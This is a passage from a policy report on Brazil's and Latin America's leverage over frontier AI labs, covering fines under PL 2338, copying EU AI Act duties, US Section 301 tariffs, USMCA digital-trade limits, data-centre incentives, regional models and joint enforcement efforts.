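Even at the lowest share, a block as long as X's would cost nearly six times the fixed limit, and losing Brazil for a year would cost 55 times the limit. A 2 per cent chance of losing a year's Brazilian revenue should therefore worry a lab slightly more than a guaranteed fine of 50 million reais. The 2 per cent column matters only if the final law lets the regulator use the higher of its two limits, which the Senate draft left unclear.

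The table leaves out both the money a blocked lab would save by not serving its Brazilian users and the revenue it would lose because some of them would not return. The fine could also be larger if the ANPD counted several violations, because the limit applies to each one. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the OECD. For OpenAI, 3 per cent would be about 1.5 billion dollars, or 165 times the Brazilian limit.

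Suppose complying with a Brazilian rule on training data required a new training run costing 100 million dollars. Paying the maximum fine ten times would cost OpenAI less than that, but losing a year of business in Brazil would cost it more. The threat of exclusion could therefore justify changing the model when the fine could not. However, that threat is hard to make believable. A court may block a company that openly defies its orders, but it would struggle to justify cutting off millions of people because a lab's summary of its training data was too vague. For ordinary breaches, the lab would probably expect only the fine.

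### Copying a standard that labs already meet

Brazil could avoid much of this problem by asking for what the EU already requires. The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them by requesting documents, evaluating models, and restricting or recalling models, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. A lab that has prepared its documents for the EU could send them to Brazil at little cost, so it has little reason to resist. Barbieri Advogados estimates that a compliance programme for the AI Act would cover most of what Brazil's bill would require.

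Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that European requirements will spread if producing one set of evidence for all countries costs a lab less than producing a different set for each. He expects this to work best in countries that import AI. He proposes a standard summary of each evaluation, stating the model version, the testers' access and methods, and the hazards they covered. A regulator elsewhere could then judge the test without repeating it. This would suit the ANPD, which could read a competent evaluation more easily than it could run one.

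Copying EU rules matters most for the duties that labs can confine to Europe. Brazilians already benefit from safety training that a lab applies to the shared model, but the lab can decline to give them the documents behind it until Brazilian law requires them. A common rule would also make a standard harder to abandon. If the EU relaxed its requirements, a lab that wanted to stop testing would still have to satisfy Brazil, and South Korea too if it adopted the same duty. South Korea is the only other jurisdiction in the study by Schwab and colleagues that has made binding rules for general-purpose developers on its own initiative.

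Relying on Europe has risks. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026) noted in September that the EU was still changing its rules and that many of the issues that matter most to developers remained unclear. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, considers enforcement against frontier labs politically fragile and thinks countries without such labs should focus on how people deploy AI. If the Commission hesitated to act, Brazil would have to enforce any copy of the EU's rules with its own, much smaller fines.

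Few governments have followed the EU so far. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the US think tank CEPA, found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. It singled out Peru for two AI laws that resemble the European model, but cited analysts who warned that Peru lacks the oversight to make them work. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes a wider concern that European rules may not fit developing countries' economies, social norms and enforcement capacity.

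Brazil could deal with part of that concern by adding a small requirement to the European one, that labs also test their models' refusals in Brazilian Portuguese and Guaraní. A lab preparing evidence for Brussels has little reason to run these tests, but they would add little cost if they used the European format. If they showed that the model gave dangerous answers in Guaraní that it refused to give in English, the lab could correct this in later training, and the correction would also reach Guaraní speakers in Paraguay.

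## What weakens these countries' bargaining position, and does acting together help?

The United States can make it costly for Latin American countries to regulate American technology companies, because it buys much of what the region exports. Since July 2026 Brazil has faced a 25 per cent US tariff on certain goods, partly because its courts fined and blocked American social networks. Mexico has agreed by treaty not to make certain demands of software companies. Regional cooperation has so far done little to offset this pressure, and no group of Latin American governments is known to have imposed a binding demand on a frontier lab.

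### The US trade case against Brazil

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate another country's practices and respond with tariffs, even if those practices break no agreement. According to USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), a practice can be "unreasonable" if it is unfair and inequitable and also burdens US commerce.

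USTR opened the case against Brazil on 15 July 2025. It covered six areas, including ethanol and illegal deforestation, and made four main digital complaints:

- The Supreme Court had made social media companies liable for more of their users' posts.
- Brazilian courts had issued secret orders to remove posts and accounts, and had backed them with fines, suspensions and threats to prosecute executives.
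- Limits on sending personal data abroad could stop a company from serving Brazilians from US servers.
- The central bank favoured Pix, its own instant payment system, over foreign competitors.

The complaint about data transfers is the most relevant to AI, because a lab that answers Brazilian users from servers in Virginia depends on such transfers. It was also an old complaint, as several of USTR's annual reports on trade barriers list the LGPD (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

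On 1 June 2026 USTR (2026) found Brazilian practices in all six areas "actionable", which means it could impose tariffs. The digital findings concerned the secret court orders, the fines and asset freezes that enforced them, the shutdown of a site, and Pix. Cannistra and Lee (2026), in *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable*, name the suspensions of X in 2024 and of the video platform Rumble, which began in February 2025. They add that USTR made no finding for now on the Supreme Court's liability ruling or on data transfers, so it could still return to both.

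None of the findings concerned an AI rule. Brazil had no general AI law to object to. In October, the AI bill, PL 2338, was still before the Chamber of Deputies with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias.

USTR (2026) announced the 25 per cent tariff on 15 July, and it took effect a week later. Coffee, beef and some orange products were exempt (Xinhua, *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil*, 2026). In February the US Supreme Court struck down earlier tariffs of 50 per cent on Brazilian goods because emergency legislation did not give the president the power to impose them. The new tariff rests on Section 301, a firmer legal basis, so Brazil cannot count on the courts to remove it too.

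On 25 November USTR proposed a further 10 per cent tariff on finished aircraft and higher duties on sugar. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the measures were meant "to help bring Brazil to the table", according to Xinhua's *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports* (2026). The Rio Times' *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar* (2026) reported on 3 December that sugar imported above the quota would face a duty of 44 to 60 US cents per kilogram. Raw sugar then sold for less than that on the world market, at about 40 cents per kilogram. Comments close on 30 December, and USTR will hold a hearing on 14 January 2027.

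### Brazil's defence

In its *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026), the Government of Brazil argues that its rules apply equally to domestic and foreign companies. The best-known disputes involve American platforms because the largest platforms are American, which does not prove discrimination. Brazil also argues that fines for ignoring a court order are normal in any legal system, and that the United States should have taken its trade complaints to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

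The equal-treatment argument is convincing, but it does not resolve a narrower complaint about orders with worldwide effect. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the largest American business association, accepts that Brazil may control content within its borders but objects to orders that also remove it in the United States. Brazil could meet this objection by limiting its orders to users in Brazil.

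American opinion is also divided on the tariff. The Chamber of Commerce supported USTR's findings but asked it to negotiate reforms instead of imposing tariffs that would hurt US manufacturers. *Comments to the U.S. Trade Representative on USTR 2025 0043* (2025), from the campaign group Public Citizen, denied that sanctions had any legal basis.

### What the tariffs mean for AI rules

USTR has already found that the enforcement methods that worked best against X are actionable. A Brazilian court would be repeating that conduct if it blocked a chatbot whose owner defied its orders, or froze the owner's money. The Brazilian government wants to sell aircraft, so it cares about these findings even if a judge may not.

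The cost would also fall on the wrong people, since the lab would pay none of the tariff. If an American airline bought a Brazilian aircraft for 30 million dollars, the proposed tariff would add 3 million. The duty on three such aircraft would equal the largest fine that PL 2338 allows per violation, about 9 million dollars. Aircraft makers and sugar growers gain little from AI regulation, so they would have a strong reason to lobby against it.

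The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked USTR to use its talks with Brazil to address proposed AI legislation and data-centre obligations, though it acknowledged that these were beyond the scope of the investigation. A duty only to provide documents would be hard to present as unfair, particularly if the EU already required the same documents. Article 65 of PL 2338, on payment for training data, would be easier to present as unfair because it would transfer money from American developers to Brazilian rights holders.

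The digital markets bill gives some evidence of how Brazil responds to US pressure. Brazilian officials believe the November proposal was meant partly to discourage them from regulating large technology companies and partly to obtain a deal on critical minerals (Pordeus León, 2026, *Governo avalia que novo tarifaço dos EUA busca proteger big techs*). A week before the proposal, the Chamber of Deputies had been negotiating changes to the bill under US pressure (Verenicz, 2026, *Sob pressão dos EUA, Câmara negocia mudanças em projeto*). Deputies passed the bill on 3 December, eight days after the proposal. US pressure may have softened the text, but Brazilian lobbies also wanted changes, so the effect of US pressure alone is hard to measure.

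Brazil can resist US pressure more easily than its neighbours. Only about 12 per cent of its exports went to the United States in 2024, compared with more than 80 per cent of Mexico's. Pordeus León reports that Brazil's total exports grew by 13.3 per cent in 2026 up to November, despite the US tariff. That figure includes exports to other countries and many goods exempt from the tariff, so it does not show that the tariff was harmless to the industries subject to it.

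Brazil's government told the United States that it would "not yield to this type of threat" and did not rule out retaliation, according to Xinhua's *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs* (2026). A Brazilian law of April 2025 allows the government to respond to foreign trade measures by suspending intellectual property obligations, among other steps. Suspending them could in principle hurt American software companies directly, but it would also make Brazil less attractive to the investors it is courting.

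### What Mexico has promised not to demand

Mexico's limits are more precise than Brazil's because they are written into a treaty. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA, or T-MEC in Spanish), in force since July 2020, covers digital trade in chapter 19.

Article 19.16 prohibits a government from requiring access to a company's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for selling or using the software in its territory. It protects only software whose owner comes from one of the other two countries, so it covers OpenAI but not a Chinese developer. A regulator or court may still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection or court case, if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure.

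Suppose Mexico's health regulator wants to check a medical chatbot before clinics use it. The regulator can ask for error rates, documentation and an account to run its own tests, but it cannot require the source code as a condition of approval. If the chatbot later gives a patient dangerous advice, investigators can demand the relevant code.

It is unclear whether the article protects a model's weights. The treaty defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result. Weights are numbers a program uses, and nobody wrote them as source code, so Mexico could argue that it may ask for them. A lab would answer that the weights determine the result and are worth far more than the code. Regulators could avoid this argument by testing the model through an ordinary account, which is usually more informative than reading the weights.

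Three other articles matter for AI. Article 19.12 bars Mexico from requiring companies to use local servers as a condition of doing business. Article 19.11 protects cross-border data transfers, but it lets a government restrict them if the restriction is necessary for a legitimate public purpose and does not discriminate. Article 19.17 prevents governments from treating online services as the creators of other people's content when deciding who is liable for harm. That protection doesn't cover content the company helped create, so a lab would struggle to use it for its chatbot's own answers.

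The chapter does not cover government procurement, so a Mexican ministry can require local storage in a contract even though Congress cannot require it of every company. General exceptions, such as those for public morals, health and privacy, would also help Mexico defend rules against sexual deepfakes.

| AI rule | Mexico, under USMCA | Brazil, under Section 301 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over source code before sale | Blocked for US and Canadian owners | No treaty ban; not among the 2026 findings |
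| Hand over source code in one investigation | Allowed with safeguards | Not among the findings |
| Supply test results, impact assessments or a training-data summary | Allowed if the rule treats companies equally | Not among the findings; US business wants AI bills discussed |
| Keep users' data on local servers | Blocked for private services, allowed in public contracts | USTR complained about transfer limits in 2025 but made no finding |
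| Hold a lab liable for its chatbot's answers | Allowed, because the lab helped to create them | USTR complained about platform liability in 2025 but made no finding |
| Block a service that defies a court | No specific ban; a block would have to avoid discrimination | Found actionable in the case of social media |

Only governments can bring a case under the chapter, so a lab would have to persuade Washington to act for it. The agreement set its first joint review for 1 July 2026. If all three governments confirm they want to continue, it runs until 2042. Otherwise they review it every year, and it expires in 2036. The digital rules bind Mexico throughout that process unless a government withdraws, which takes six months' notice. But each review gives the United States a chance to ask for stricter digital rules in return for Mexico's continued access to its market.

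### Digital promises by smaller countries

In November 2025 the White House announced trade frameworks with Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala. Argentina agreed to recognise the United States as a country with adequate data protection and not to discriminate against American digital services. Guatemala promised to avoid digital services taxes and measures that discriminate against American digital products.

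Under these terms, Argentina could still require every chatbot to label its images or check users' ages. It would have a harder time using the weakness of US privacy law as a reason to stop a lab from sending Argentine data to California. Guatemala could adopt a general testing rule, but a rule that applied only to companies above a very high revenue threshold could provoke a complaint, because nearly all such companies would be American.

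The older US agreements with Chile and Colombia protect digital products from discrimination but have no clause on source code. Chile and Mexico belong to the trans-Pacific trade agreement CPTPP, whose source-code clause covers only mass-market software and excludes critical infrastructure. The United States is not a member, but an American lab might try to use the clause if a subsidiary in a member country owned its software.

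### Data centres and the threat to train elsewhere

Technology companies warn that strict AI rules will drive investment out of the region. Governments take these warnings seriously because they are competing for data centres. In September 2025 Brazil created Redata, a scheme that suspended federal taxes on servers and other equipment. In return, operators had to reserve at least 10 per cent of their new capacity for the Brazilian market, invest 2 per cent of the value of the equipment in Brazilian research, and use clean energy.

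Brazil launched the scheme through a provisional measure, which lapses unless Congress converts it into law. It lapsed in February 2026, after deputies approved a replacement bill but before the Senate voted. The uncertainty over taxes probably worried investors more than PL 2338 did, because it affected the price of every server they wanted to import.

The best evidence for the companies' warning comes from Argentina, where OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent in October 2025 for a data centre that could cost up to 25 billion dollars. Argentina has no general AI law, and President Javier Milei has promised light regulation. But it also offers large tax benefits to big investors and good conditions for wind power in Patagonia, so it is unclear which of these mattered. The letter of intent also does not oblige anyone to build.

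Brazil provides evidence against the warning that AI regulation drives investment away. In December 2025, a year after the Senate passed PL 2338 and while Brazil was in open dispute with American platforms, TikTok announced a data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará worth more than 200 billion reais (about 36 billion dollars). Brazil's finance ministry has also estimated that about 60 per cent of the country's digital processing takes place abroad, even though Brazil had no AI law to drive it away, and blamed the cost of equipment.

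Rules can nevertheless change a project. In 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly reversed the permit for a Google data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, because of concerns about water, and Google decided to redesign it. Amazon still announced a $4 billion investment in Chilean data centres the following year. Companies appear to tolerate demanding local conditions where they want to serve local customers.

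The warning is more plausible for training than for data centres in general, because labs can train models wherever electricity and chips are cheapest. However, frontier labs do not currently train their main models in Latin America, so the region has little of this work to lose. Training abroad would also exempt a lab only from rules on the training itself, such as paying authors. Brazilian rules would still apply to the service it offers in Brazil.

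Governments could use their incentives to bargain. Redata's 10 per cent condition shows that Brazil was willing to attach demands to tax relief. A similar condition could give universities or the ANPD computing time to test models, but it would bind the data centre's operator, which is often a different company from the lab.

### Regional models as an alternative

A country can bargain harder with foreign AI developers if it has a good alternative to their models. Latam-GPT is the region's best-known attempt to build one. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) launched it in February 2026 with contributions from institutions in many Latin American countries. The model has about 70 billion parameters, and CENIA reported a development budget of only about 550,000 dollars.

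CENIA could work so cheaply because it started from Llama 3.1, which Meta published in 2024, instead of training a model from scratch. It continued the training on Amazon's cloud with more text from and about Latin America. This approach can improve a model's knowledge of local history, law and expressions but seldom adds much general reasoning ability. Latam-GPT therefore probably performs about as well as Llama 3.1 on difficult tasks, far behind the models foreign labs now sell.

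Brazil has more published measurements. In 2023 Ramon Pires and colleagues at the Brazilian company Maritaca AI continued training English-centred models on Portuguese text, using 3 per cent or less of the original training budget. Across 14 Portuguese datasets, the largest model, Sabiá-65B, performed about as well as the version of GPT-3.5 then available. The company reported in 2024 that a successor, Sabiá-3, matched the average performance of leading models on Brazilian professional and academic exams, at a third to a quarter of the price per unit of text.

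These results show that specialisation is a cheap way to do well on local exams. They are weaker evidence about writing software or carrying out long tasks, which the exams did not measure, and the foreign models in the comparisons are long out of date. Brazil's national AI plan of 2024 promised about 23 billion reais over four years, including money for a supercomputer and Portuguese-language models. The plan also has to pay for research, training and public services, and even the full amount is small compared with what the largest labs spend in a single year.

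For a ministry that wants to classify complaints or summarise rulings, a regional model may already be good enough, and the ministry can run it on its own servers. That gives it a credible reason to reject a lab's terms. A regional model helps a consumer regulator much less, because ordinary users will not give up a stronger chatbot for a weaker one. Latam-GPT also depends on Meta's published weights, so its makers would need another starting point if American companies stopped publishing theirs.

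### The joint action on ChatGPT

The most direct attempt at joint enforcement came from the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, which brings together authorities from Latin America, Spain and Portugal. In May 2023 its members announced a coordinated action on ChatGPT. They were concerned about the legal ground for using personal data, the information OpenAI gave users, the lack of age checks and the transfer of data to others without consent.

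The network cannot fine a company or order it to do anything. Each member has to open a case under its own law, and their powers differ widely. No joint order or fine against OpenAI is known to have followed. The action may have helped smaller authorities learn which questions to ask, but Mexico has since abolished INAI, one of the network's leading members.

Italy's data protection authority achieved more by acting alone. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there. The service returned four weeks later with a clearer privacy notice, an age question and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The Italian authority could impose large fines under EU law, a power the Ibero-American authorities outside Europe lacked.

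### Declarations and networks

Latin American governments have cooperated more readily on principles. In Santiago in October 2023, ministers and senior officials adopted a declaration on ethical AI and agreed to work towards a regional council. A ministerial meeting in Cartagena produced another declaration in August 2024, and ministers and senior officials approved a roadmap in Montevideo that October. These texts encourage governments to share experience and respect human rights, but they impose no duties on companies.

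Brazil has also used BRICS, the group that includes China, India, Russia and South Africa. At their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, the leaders issued a statement supporting a central role for the United Nations in AI governance, each country's right to regulate, and fair payment for rights holders whose work AI companies use. This gave Brazil diplomatic support for its copyright clauses, but the statement is not binding, and members with their own AI companies may be reluctant to make them pay.

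No Latin American country was among the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and compare their methods. Brazil and Chile had taken part in the diplomacy on AI safety, signing the Bletchley Declaration a year earlier, but they were not part of the testing.

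Their absence has practical effects. In June 2025 the network published a joint test of how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay but not Spanish or Portuguese. A Brazilian or Chilean institute could have proposed adding both languages and obtained results that its country's regulators could use. Membership would still not have given it power over a lab, since the institutes depend largely on labs giving them access voluntarily.

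### What a binding joint demand would take

Brazil, Mexico, Colombia and Chile have about 415 million people, almost as many as the EU, but at market exchange rates they produce only a little over 4 per cent of world output, against roughly 17 per cent for the EU. Acting together would give them roughly twice Brazil's economic weight, which would help but would not by itself persuade a lab to change a model for the whole world.

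The four governments also want different things. Chile and Colombia have shown little interest in strict AI rules, and Mexico has to consider Washington's reaction before each trade review. A common statute is therefore unlikely in the next few years.

A joint demand for documents would be easier, because it needs no new treaty or statute. Brazil's ANPD and Colombia's SIC could send a lab the same questions on the same day, each under its own data protection law. They could ask how the lab removes personal data from training sets and how its safeguards perform in Spanish and Portuguese. The lab could answer both authorities with one file, and each could fine it for refusing. USMCA would allow Mexico's anti-corruption ministry to join, since the questions do not require source code. Chile's data protection agency could follow once it opens in October 2027.
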